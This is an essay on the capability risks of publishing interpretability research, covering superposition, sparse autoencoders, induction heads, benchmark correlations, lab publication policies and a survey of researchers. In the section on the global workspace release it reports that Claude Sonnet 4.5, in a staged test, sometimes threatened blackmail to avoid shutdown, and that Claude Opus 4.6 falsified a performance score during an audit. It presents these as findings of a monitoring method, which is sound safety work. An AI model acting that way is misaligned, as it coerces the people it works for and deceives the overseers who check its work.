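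## Whether risky results can be recognised before publication

Goodfire's chief scientist could imagine selling methods that bring a small, bounded gain in capabilities, but someone has to estimate that gain before the sale. Hobbhahn and Chan's selective publication requires a similar estimate for each finished result. Nanda and Casper's advice to choose safer research requires an estimate even earlier, when the team has only a research question.

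### The "one tech tree" claim

In strategy games, a tech tree shows which inventions a player must make before others become available. The commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* who compared the theory of neural networks to quantum mechanics, apparently Lucius Bushnaq, called that theory "all one tech tree". The commenter thought powerful AI comes earlier in the tree than alignment, so anyone who solved alignment would probably have worked out most of how to build powerful AI along the way, perhaps by accident.

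The commenter expects that people will often learn only years after publication whether an insight helps safety or capability more. If so, authors can't make the comparison that Hobbhahn and Chan ask for. This matters less to a reviewer who only wants to know whether a result is dangerous. The commenter also believes that the ability to improve a network grows roughly in proportion to people's understanding of it. If that is right, the reviewer can judge the danger by how much the result explains, without predicting any particular use. But the reviewer would then also flag the results that matter most for safety.

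The participant who rejected general caution about interpretability still accepted that people can recognise obviously risky results, and gave the example of physicists who withheld research on a material for slowing neutrons, apparently graphite. Another participant pointed out that the scientists who worked on nuclear fission weren't trying to make weapons, but many other people were. A researcher's intentions are therefore a poor guide to what others will do with a result.

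An interpretability result is easy to recognise as risky if a reviewer can describe the steps from it to a stronger or cheaper model, as when a theory comes with a design for a cheaper network. A result is much harder to judge if its use depends on a fact that the reviewer doesn't know, or that nobody knows yet.

### Forecasts about superposition

In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan made a forecast about superposition that people can now compare with events. They thought a breakthrough might reduce the compute transformers need by a factor of ten. But they thought a sparse coding scheme was less likely to advance capabilities than a basic insight that let researchers read overlapping features everywhere in a network.

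According to Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a 2022 study of superposition in toy networks prompted efforts to separate the overlapping features, while work on the theory continued in parallel. Those efforts led to sparse autoencoders. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used the theory to explain why larger language models perform better.

They used a slightly modified version of Anthropic's toy network, which compresses a list of features and tries to recover it:

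*h* = *W*ᵀ*x*
*y* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *x* holds the strengths of *n* features, *h* is a much shorter list of *m* numbers, and *y* is the network's reconstruction of *x*. The network learns *W* and *b*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With little superposition, the network represents the most common features and drops the rest, so its error depends on how common the dropped features are. With strong superposition, it represents all the features in overlapping directions. When many directions share a space of *m* dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√*m*. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/*m*.

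Real language models follow nearly the same rule. In four families of open models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/*m* raised to the power 0.91, where *m* is the model's width. But in the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as *m* to the power 2.52, so doubling the width took about 5.7 times as many parameters.

Liu and colleagues propose that developers could train smaller models to match larger ones by encouraging superposition. They did not test this by training a smaller language model. Their best support is nGPT, an existing architecture that trains faster and keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. They interpret the fixed length as a way of promoting superposition.

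Hobbhahn and Chan were right that the theory would suggest ways to build models that use less compute, but they had imagined that the same breakthrough would make transformers easier to interpret. If Liu and colleagues are right, developers would save compute by packing features together more tightly, which would probably make networks harder to interpret. A reviewer in 2023 who approved the theory expecting it to make models more transparent could have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

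### What followed sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders became popular with interpretability researchers in 2023, and by February 2025 a team mostly at Meta had used one to train language models. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, believed they were the first to use one in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their method, CoCoMix, works as follows:

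1. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations of GPT-2, a small older model, into features, which the researchers call concepts.
2. For each token, the researchers estimate how much each concept affects GPT-2's prediction of the next token, and select the most influential ones.
3. The new model learns to predict the selected concepts as well as the next token.
4. It compresses its predicted concepts into a single vector and inserts this beside the token's own activations, where later layers can use both.

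A model with 1.38 billion parameters matched the performance of an ordinarily trained model using 21.5% fewer training tokens. The sparse autoencoder seems to have contributed, because a smaller model performed worse when it predicted GPT-2's raw activations instead of the concepts the autoencoder had separated.

However, CoCoMix also needs more computation per token than ordinary training, because it inserts a vector for every token and so doubles the number of positions that later layers process. A 21.5% reduction in tokens offsets at most a 27% increase in computation per token, since 1/0.785 is about 1.27. If all layers normally use about the same amount of computation, CoCoMix reduces the total only when the vectors are inserted in roughly the last quarter of the network. The method may still appeal to a developer who is short of good text and has compute to spare. *Follow the Features*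 (2026) likewise uses sparse autoencoder features to reduce the data needed for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

The safety benefits have also been smaller than many people hoped. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders improved probes. Probes that used them did better on some individual datasets, but adding these probes to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for finding faulty data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods achieved similar results. Google DeepMind found much the same when it tried to use sparse autoencoders on practical safety problems.

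Hobbhahn and Chan's low estimate for sparse coding looks reasonable so far. A capability use did appear within two years, but the method saves only a fifth of the training text and needs extra compute, so the gain is much less than a tenfold saving. Their comparison with a general method for reading features, which they considered more dangerous, remains untested because nobody has produced such a method.

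A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose one person in 2023 had given a 10% chance of a tenfold saving by now and another had given 30%. If nobody has achieved one, the first person gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 70%, so the evidence favours the first by only about 1.3 to 1. The outcome itself is also hard to confirm, since a company that had made such a saving might keep it secret.

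### Whether anyone foresaw the use of induction heads

Interpretability researchers began debating publication after H3 had appeared, and nobody in the main discussions of 2023 mentioned having predicted that induction heads would help designers replace attention. Hobbhahn and Chan already had this example when they wrote that interpretability could motivate other people's capability work. Their list of routes to capability therefore partly describes what had already happened, and the fact that it covers the induction heads case doesn't show that they would have predicted it.

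A careful reviewer in 2022 might have noticed one warning sign. To test their explanation, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head, which normally takes two layers. Because this change gave a small network a new ability, a reviewer looking for ways to build better networks could reasonably have flagged it.

Fu and colleagues' use of the work was harder to predict. They turned it into tests for state space models and found, by running them, that existing models did badly, which made the tests valuable. To predict this in early 2022, a reviewer would have had to guess both that these models had trouble with recall and that fixing it would improve their performance on ordinary text.

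The best person to ask would have been a specialist in alternatives to the attention mechanism. That specialist would also have been among the people most likely to use what they learned, so a team that consults one takes some of the risk it is trying to assess. Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to ask someone more senior would help only if that person also knew the right neighbouring field.

In 2023, Nanda predicted that his grokking paper wouldn't directly help capabilities. He could be right about that paper, but a general rule that research on small algorithmic tasks is harmless would be wrong, because Hyena's designers had already drawn on OpenAI's grokking paper by then.

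The induction heads case only partly supports the claim that uses become clear years later. The first use appeared within a year, but it took longer to see how much it mattered because companies did not release large models with Mamba layers until 2024 and 2025. Reviewers looking shortly after publication could have seen that the finding had a use, but they would still have had to guess how large the effect would be.

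### Scoring safety benchmarks against capability

Some researchers have tried to replace intuitions about safety research with measurements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure general capability instead. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

They began by giving each model a single capability score. They tested 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the results in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. This stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the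 first principal component. A model's capability score is

capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

where PC₁ is the list of weights. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*k*(*k*² − 1))

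where *k* is the number of models, *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and no models tie. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. The table gives some results for chat models. Ren and colleagues arranged every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
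|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
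| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. On a few others, more capable models did worse.

For each disputed area, Ren and colleagues also wrote out plausible arguments for and against working on it. They concluded that such arguments predict the correlations poorly and that it is hard to know in advance which benchmarks are independent of capability. Calibration is one example. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. On language questions, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for another,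 the root mean squared calibration error.

The Brier score combines the squared calibration error with a second term, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that an answer is right. This term is 0.09 for a model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and 0.24 for one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets a better Brier score. A reviewer who knew only that the Brier score and calibration error both concerned calibration could easily have put them in the same category.

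This is good evidence against sorting research by its label, but a team can't use the method to decide whether to publish an interpretability result. The method requires an established benchmark and scores from dozens of finished models, and an unpublished idea has neither. Ren and colleagues left out research on making models transparent because it had no well-established benchmarks.

The correlations also don't show what effect the research has. More capable models tend to score higher on TruthfulQA, for example, but that doesn't mean research on truthfulness makes models more capable. Someone could discover a way to make models avoid misconceptions that helped with nothing else, and the correlation across existing models would still be high.

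A team could train two copies of a model, one with its new method and one without, and compare them on safety and capability. Goodfire did something similar when it trained Gemma to make fewer false claims, and found little change on general tests. The comparison can reveal a direct effect on the model tested, though it may miss effects that appear only in larger models. It also cannot show whether an outsider will use an explanation to design a new architecture. For example, a team that described induction heads without changing the model would have measured no difference.

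### Predicting results with language models

Since 2025, researchers have studied whether language models can predict the results of experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reads descriptions of two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. The paper tests the system on 1,585 checked cases and compares it with 25 experts on 45 of the harder ones. It also tests the system on unpublished projects, which are closer to what a publication review would handle. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach by training fairly small models on 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards.

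*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses records of more than 2,600 experiments to test predictions about changes to how developers train and run models. Giving a language model lessons from earlier experiments improved the correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27 within the same research setting. Experience from three other projects also helped a predictor choose among changes to the Qwen3 model, reducing its regret (how far the chosen change falls short of the best one available) by 78% compared with having no experience.

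These systems come closer than *Safetywashing* to what a reviewer needs, because they evaluate an idea before anyone tests it. A reviewer could describe a possible use of an interpretability finding and ask whether it would beat the standard method. But the reviewer must think of the use first, so even a system that correctly predicted H3's performance would not have helped someone in 2022 who hadn't thought of H3.

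Reviewers would also need to check that such a system beats a very simple guess, because otherwise its predictions give no useful information about the particular idea. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, makes this comparison for predicted scores. Its baselines for the next experiment's score are the last experiment's score and the best score so far.

A good predictor of experiment results would itself be dangerous. Its developers mainly want to use it to save compute by running only the most promising experiments, which speeds up AI research. An interpretability team that used one to check its findings would also get a ranked list of the best ways to exploit them. If the predictor ran on another company's computers, the team would have to send that company the finding it was thinking of withholding.

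### What an imperfect review would withhold

Even a fairly accurate review would withhold mostly harmless results if hazardous ones are rare. In a hypothetical example, a field produces 100 results, two of them hazardous. A review catches 80% of the hazardous results and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it withholds 1.6 hazardous results and 9.8 harmless ones, so only 14% of the withheld results are hazardous. The review still reduces the average number of hazardous results published from two to 0.4.

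The table compares this with a blanket rule that withholds everything and a narrow rule that reviews only ten foundational results. The narrow rule is just as accurate on the results it reviews.

| Rule | Hazardous results withheld | Harmless results withheld | Hazardous share of withheld results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold everything | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Review all 100 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% |
| Review ten, including both hazardous results | 1.6 | 0.8 | 67% |
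| Review ten, including one hazardous result | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |

Reviewing all 100 results withholds about six harmless results for each hazardous one it stops, so it is better than publishing everything if publishing a hazardous result does more than about six times as much harm as withholding a harmless one. Compared with review, the blanket rule stops another 0.4 hazardous results but withholds another 88.2 harmless ones, or about 220 for each additional hazardous result. It is better than review only if publishing a hazardous result does more than about 220 times as much harm as withholding a harmless one. That is possible if effects are heavy-tailed, since one of the two hazardous results might do far more damage than the average suggests.

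The narrow rule is much better if reviewers know which topics to check. When both hazardous results are among the ten, it stops as many as the full review and withholds only 0.8 harmless results. But if one of them looks like an ordinary circuit, as the induction heads work might have, reviewers never examine it under the narrow rule, and 1.2 hazardous results are published on average. A team could reduce this danger by also reviewing any result, whatever its topic, if someone can name a specific way to use it to build a better model.

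The 80% figure may be too high for indirect uses, which reviewers have to imagine for themselves. If the full review caught only 40% of hazardous results and still made the same number of false alarms, it would withhold about 12 harmless results for each hazardous one.

It would also take a long time to find out how accurate reviewers are. If two in every hundred results are hazardous, reviewers would need to record predictions for about 1,000 results to cover 20 hazardous ones, and then wait to see how the results are used. Withheld results would be especially hard to score, because nobody outside the group could have misused them. Reviewers could get some evidence sooner by recording which uses they expect from each paper they release and comparing these with the papers that later cite it.

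## What laboratories and researchers say and do

Anthropic, whose work on induction heads started the dispute, has a formal procedure for reviewing findings that might speed up capabilities. Outsiders know that it exists but know little about how it works.

### Anthropic's stated policy

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023 and still on the company's website in July 2026, divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models more efficient or better at tasks in general. Anthropic generally doesn't publish this research, to avoid speeding up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. "Alignment science", which includes mechanistic interpretability, checks whether models are aligned and how far those training methods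 can be trusted.

Anthropic had also delayed releasing a model. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began releasing the model after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

A reader on LessWrong understood the policy to mean that Anthropic publishes nearly everything except capabilities research, and doubted that this was the right place to draw the line. The reader argued that much of Claude's value came from human feedback, which Anthropic counts as alignment work, so by holding Claude back the company had apparently already treated some alignment research as too risky to share. The reader also pointed to the newly released Hyena paper, which credited interpretability research, and suggested that more interpretability work should perhaps stay private.

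An Anthropic employee, apparently Chris Olah, said that the company doesn't regard any research area as automatically safe to publish. It considers each release separately and weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal infohazard review. He didn't think it would be responsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish.

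This is close to what Hobbhahn and Chan recommended at about the same time. Anthropic's refusal to give details is reasonable for the topics, since a list of findings it won't publish would show competitors where to look, but it is less convincing for the review procedure. Anthropic could say who carries out the review, how long it takes and whether an author can appeal, all without revealing any findings. Conjecture's published policy contains much of this information.

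The reply also dates from 2023, when Anthropic had only just begun to sell access to Claude, and a company can apply a case-by-case policy more loosely or more strictly over the years without rewording it. Anthropic withholds information more visibly under its current safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It publishes Risk Reports on its models but removes some sensitive details, for example about training methods and the organisations it works with. It also aims to have credible outside parties review the reports. Readers can see that something is missing from a redacted report, which they can't when a paper simply leaves a result out. But they can't see why it was removed. Anthropic might remove a training method because publishing it would speed up AI in general or because a particular rival would copy it.

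### OpenAI's two reasons

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while making it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Interpretability research could fall into either category. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, but didn't say how much each reason counted.

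It is hard to learn anything about OpenAI's attitude to capability risk from this, because if either reason was enough by itself, the company would have published the same report without the other.

### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

Google DeepMind's reported reasons for withholding research are mostly commercial. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays that "strategic" papers on generative AI have to wait six months, and that researchers often have to persuade several staff members that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the original transformer research today. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the stricter review applies to papers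 that might interest competitors.

Some of the withheld work had little to do with building stronger models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports, citing researchers, that DeepMind held back results in which Google's own models performed worse and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Evidence of a model's weaknesses can help its developer improve it, but it also helps users and regulators decide how far to trust the model. A policy aimed at capability risk would usually favour publishing such evidence.

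The rules drew criticism for slowing the field down. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of an AI startup said the rules would stifle innovation. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* similarly lists private research among the things holding AI back, because companies no longer exchange ideas as they once did. Someone who fears rapid progress could welcome this slowdown. Commercial secrecy may well have kept more capability research private than any infohazard policy has.

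A fixed embargo may delay outside teams by less than its full length, because one of them may rediscover the finding before it ends. If 50 outside teams each have a 2% chance per year of finding the same thing, a six-month embargo delays them by a little under five months on average. That delay may be very valuable to a company with a product to launch, but it helps safety only if somebody uses the time, for example to test a defence or check whether the finding is dangerous.

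### How to tell capability risk from commercial secrecy

The two motives often lead to the same decision, but they can also lead to opposite ones. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Result | If the aim is to limit capabilities | If the aim is to stay ahead of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretability finding that makes training a fifth cheaper | Withhold it and don't use it | Withhold it and use it |
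| Evidence that the company's own model hides mistakes from users | Publish it | Keep it quiet |
| A tool for finding hidden goals in any model | Publish it, unless it also helps people train stronger models | Publish it for the reputation, or keep it to sell |
| Evidence that a popular training idea doesn't work | Perhaps withhold it, since it would save other developers time | Withhold it, for the same reason |

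The best test of a company's motive for withholding interpretability findings is whether it uses them to make its own models more capable, because Soares's version of research closure forbids members from doing so. Models improve for many reasons, so outsiders have almost no way to tell whether a particular improvement came from an unpublished interpretability result.

Anthropic says it withholds capabilities work to avoid speeding up AI progress, but Amodei also hopes that interpretability will give the company a commercial advantage. An interpretability result that would make Claude more useful to mortgage lenders could therefore stay private for either reason.

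Commercial secrecy can also limit what other people publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, October 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publications by the outside groups that evaluate their models. The companies were worried about trade secrets, which is a legitimate concern when evaluators see how a model works inside. But they could use the same control to suppress an unflattering result of the kind in the table's second row.

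### Institutes, training programmes and funders

Smaller organisations have been more willing to write rules about capability risk. Conjecture published a full secrecy policy, MIRI made nondisclosure its default in 2018, and Apollo Research starts projects at its most private level. None of them competes with the largest AI companies to sell frontier models, so it is easier to believe that capability risk is their real motive.

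Few other organisations seem to have had such policies. When forum users tried to list them, they named Anthropic, whose policy was less public than Conjecture's; OpenAI, which seemed to withhold capabilities research without a known policy; and MIRI. They had also heard that the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, was once developing its own rules.

Funders and training programmes choose projects before there are any results to publish or withhold. They could therefore act on Nanda and Casper's advice about research areas more easily than on Hobbhahn and Chan's advice about publication. For example, a funder might pay for lie detectors but not for research into making training more efficient. It could also ask applicants to add a paragraph on how their work would most likely be used to advance capabilities.

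Funders have supported both secret and open work. Open Philanthropy continued to give MIRI millions of dollars while most of MIRI's research was secret. Demand for interpretability training has been strong. In a comment under AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a representative of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, said that applicants and prospective mentors for its summer 2024 programme favoured work on understanding existing models, which includes interpretability and evaluations, over work on controlling AI or on theory. If supervisors pass on their habits about publication, whether relaxed or cautious, programmes like this probably spread them to a large share of new researchers.

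### What the companies have released since 2025

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all released major interpretability work since the start of 2025, including papers, software and trained models.

Anthropic published its circuit-tracing research in March 2025. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of a model, with features in place of neurons. For any given prompt, they could then graph which features influenced which others. Amodei's example of Dallas, Texas and Austin comes from this work. In May 2025 the company released software that lets anyone draw similar graphs for open-weight models. Claude's parameters remained private, so outsiders can check the method on other models but can't repeat the experiments on Claude.

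Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders for the company's open-weight Gemma models. The first version came out in 2024, and a second, for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, followed in December 2025. Training these autoencoders takes far more compute than most academics have, so the collection lets small groups do research they otherwise couldn't do. By the time of the second release, Nanda's team had cut back its own research on sparse autoencoders because of disappointing results. A company gives up little when it releases tools that its own researchers have partly moved away from, which may make such releases easier to approve, whatever the company thinks about capability risk.

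In November 2025, OpenAI published work on sparse circuits. Its researchers trained small language models in which almost all the connections between neurons were zero. Each neuron interacted with only a few others, so the researchers could find small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. That makes the design a poor way to build a stronger model, and the work is an example of the research that Casper thinks may be especially important to publish. A method for training sparse networks with much less compute would be a separate result with a much greater capability risk.

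All three companies gave outsiders methods, tools or small models but kept the internals of their most capable systems private. This limits what others can learn about how the strongest models work, even if the companies' only reason is commercial.

### The global workspace release

Anthropic's largest interpretability release of 2026, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), is harder to classify. It introduces the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active, even if the model never writes them. Anthropic calls the collection of these patterns the J-space.

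In one experiment, the researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active partway through the model's processing, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

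Anthropic emphasises monitoring as a practical use of the lens. Its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns related to being tested, it sometimes threatened blackmail. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the lens also showed a pattern for "manipulation" while the model was falsifying a performance score.

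By Hobbhahn and Chan's standards, a method for reading such signals is fairly safe to publish, but the explanation of how the model reasons is closer to the foundational insights they worry about. If solving multi-step problems depends on a small shared set of patterns, someone might try to design a network in which that set is larger or more layers can use it. Nobody has shown that this would work, but Fu and colleagues started from a similar claim, about induction heads, when they designed H3.

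Anthropic's researchers also changed the J-space through training, aiming to improve a model's conduct. They let Claude Haiku 4.5 work on tasks, stopped it at random points, and asked it a question, such as whether it should be thinking about any principles. They then trained the model on written reflections based on Anthropic's principles for its behaviour, but not on the rest of the task. Afterwards, the model behaved differently in the same kinds of situation, even when nobody asked it to reflect. A developer could try the same procedure with reflections on how to solve a problem more efficiently, so a careful reviewer would have to consider that use too.

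Anthropic published code for the core methods and, with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open-weight models. It also asked for outside opinions before the release. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces several invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

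Anthropic showed important findings to a few outsiders about a month before everyone else could read them, much as on the lowest step of Hobbhahn and Chan's ladder of release. But the invited neuroscientists were there to assess the comparison with the brain, and would be unlikely to notice a more efficient way to train a language model. To get useful advice on capability risk, Anthropic would have had to ask someone who designs architectures, and it may have asked its own staff. The public release with code doesn't show whether an infohazard review approved the paper, because we would expect the same release if there had been no review.

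### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

The best-known figures on researchers' attitudes come from AE Studio, which surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, give the exact wording of two statements about capabilities:

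- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

Respondents rated two statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, then predicted how the alignment community as a whole would respond. Most disagreed with both statements, with roughly 70% disagreeing with the first. Yet they expected the community to see capabilities and alignment as incompatible.

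Berg and colleagues' suggested explanation is that alignment researchers may believe capabilities research is moving so fast that their own work is unlikely to add much to it. The survey had no direct question about this, so it remains a guess. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing AI progress or slowing it dramatically, but they may have thought that governments or companies should do the slowing and that one researcher's restraint would achieve little.

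The 70% who disagreed with the first statement may still support withholding results, because the statement is about whether to do the research at all. It would rule out any alignment research with even a small chance of advancing capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan could reject it because they weigh that chance against the benefits. Soares could also reject it, since he wants interpretability research to continue with only some of its results kept private. A better way to measure views on withholding would be to describe a particular finding, such as a theory that explains superposition and makes training cheaper, and ask researchers whom they would show it to.

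Two respondents also told AE Studio that they found the wording of the capability questions unclear.

### Whether the sample was representative

A reader who had abandoned the survey halfway doubted that its respondents were typical. The reader had found it long and its questions poorly phrased, and expected busy senior researchers to give up or never start. The survey might also have put people off because a little-known company was running it for its own purposes. The reader therefore expected the respondents to be mostly junior, and the "leaders" among them to run small or informal groups.

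AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The survey took about 15 minutes, so the donation was worth around $160 per hour. Respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Of the respondents, 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio found that stricter rules about whom to include didn't significantly change its main results.

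This answers part of the criticism. But the list of organisations includes only those that respondents chose to name, and MIRI, Conjecture, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind aren't on it. The first three have the best-known cautious rules. Some of their staff may have answered without naming an employer, but if few of them took part, the survey missed many of the people most likely to favour secrecy. The donations also suggest that some respondents didn't meet AE Studio's own standard. AE Studio had reserved donations for alignment researchers with current grants, and it made them for 93 respondents, about three quarters of the sample.

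With 125 respondents, a figure of 70% has a sampling margin of error of about eight percentage points. Uneven participation could cause a larger error. If researchers who rejected the first statement were twice as likely to complete the survey as everyone else, the true share rejecting it would be 54%.

Uneven participation could also explain the wrong predictions. AE Studio compared respondents' predictions about the community with their own views. If cautious researchers didn't take part, the predictions might have been right about the community and wrong only about the sample. Two other results are consistent with this, because respondents again predicted a more worried community than the sample turned out to be. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also expected the community to be less hopeful than the sample was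 about making significant progress on alignment before then.

However, respondents predicted very accurately which research areas their colleagues would find promising, with interpretability and evaluations at the top. This would be less likely if the sample were badly unrepresentative. Perhaps worried people write more, so a researcher who reads many forum posts about dangerous findings and few by people who don't mind publishing would misjudge what most colleagues think.

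If the predictions were wrong, some researchers may be following a norm that few of their colleagues support. A junior researcher might keep a harmless result private because she expects disapproval that wouldn't come. Nanda describes something similar when he says that newcomers worry far too much about publication. Once they learn the survey's result, researchers who had held back out of respect for a supposed consensus might stop doing so.

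The survey is from spring 2024, before developers had done much training with interpretability tools. A company has since raised $150 million, partly to develop such training, so researchers might answer differently now.

### Why compliance is hard to measure

Surveys can measure what researchers think, but it is much harder to observe whether they follow a norm of withholding. Suppose two interpretability teams each produce 40 results in a year. One reviews them all and withholds four because they might advance capabilities. The other reviews nothing, and four of its results are too weak to publish. Each team publishes 36 papers, and readers can't tell which team reviewed its results. Readers also can't tell whether a team cut a paragraph about efficiency from a paper it published.

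Years without a dangerous publication are weak evidence too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a team has a review that stops 80% of its risky results. The team finds something risky in one year out of five. With the review, a risky paper appears in 4% of years, and without it, in 20%. After three years with no risky paper, the observer should raise the probability of a review only to 63%:

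0.96³ / (0.96³ + 0.8³) ≈ 0.63

After ten such years, the probability would still be only about 86%. This assumes that observers recognise a risky paper as soon as they see it, but they may take years to do so.

Outsiders can more easily see that a laboratory has broken a rule than that it has followed one, but only if the rule is public. Conjecture published its policy partly for this reason. Outsiders could almost never tell whether Anthropic had broken its promise to weigh each release separately, because the company could have weighed any paper it publishes and decided that the benefits were greater.

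Most information about withholding at large companies comes from employees, who are more likely to reveal some kinds than others. The scientists who talked to the *Financial Times* about Google DeepMind objected to its new rules on publishing. A researcher who agrees that her finding is dangerous has no grievance to take to a journalist, and describing the case might draw attention to the finding. Employees' accounts therefore probably overstate how much withholding is commercial rather than for safety, even if commercial withholding really is more common.

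Interpretability researchers have given few first-hand accounts of withholding their work. The reader who offered to send Hobbhahn and Chan an almost finished paper leaned towards publishing it. Anthropic's account of delaying Claude gives a date and a reason, but it concerns a model rather than an interpretability result, and the company gave it after it had started to release the model. A temporary delay can become public in this way when it ends, but permanent withholding normally stays private.

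Organisations could make their behaviour easier to check without revealing their findings. One critic said he expected Anthropic's infohazard policy to be good but couldn't be confident without seeing it. He then suggested that an outside auditor read unpublished policies and report publicly whether they were adequate. In an earlier reply about the company's policy for reporting internal violations, an Anthropic employee had said that what mattered was whether staff actually followed a policy, and that internal documents take time to prepare for release and invite misreadings. An auditor could address both points by checking records of past decisions as well as the rules.

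A simpler measure would be for each organisation to publish yearly totals. It could report, for example, that it reviewed 60 interpretability results, released 52 immediately, delayed five and withheld three, two of which also had commercial value. The last figure would help readers distinguish withholding to avoid speeding up capabilities from withholding for commercial reasons. Readers would have to trust the organisation's numbers, though, and an organisation that wanted to look responsible could count abandoned projects as withheld.

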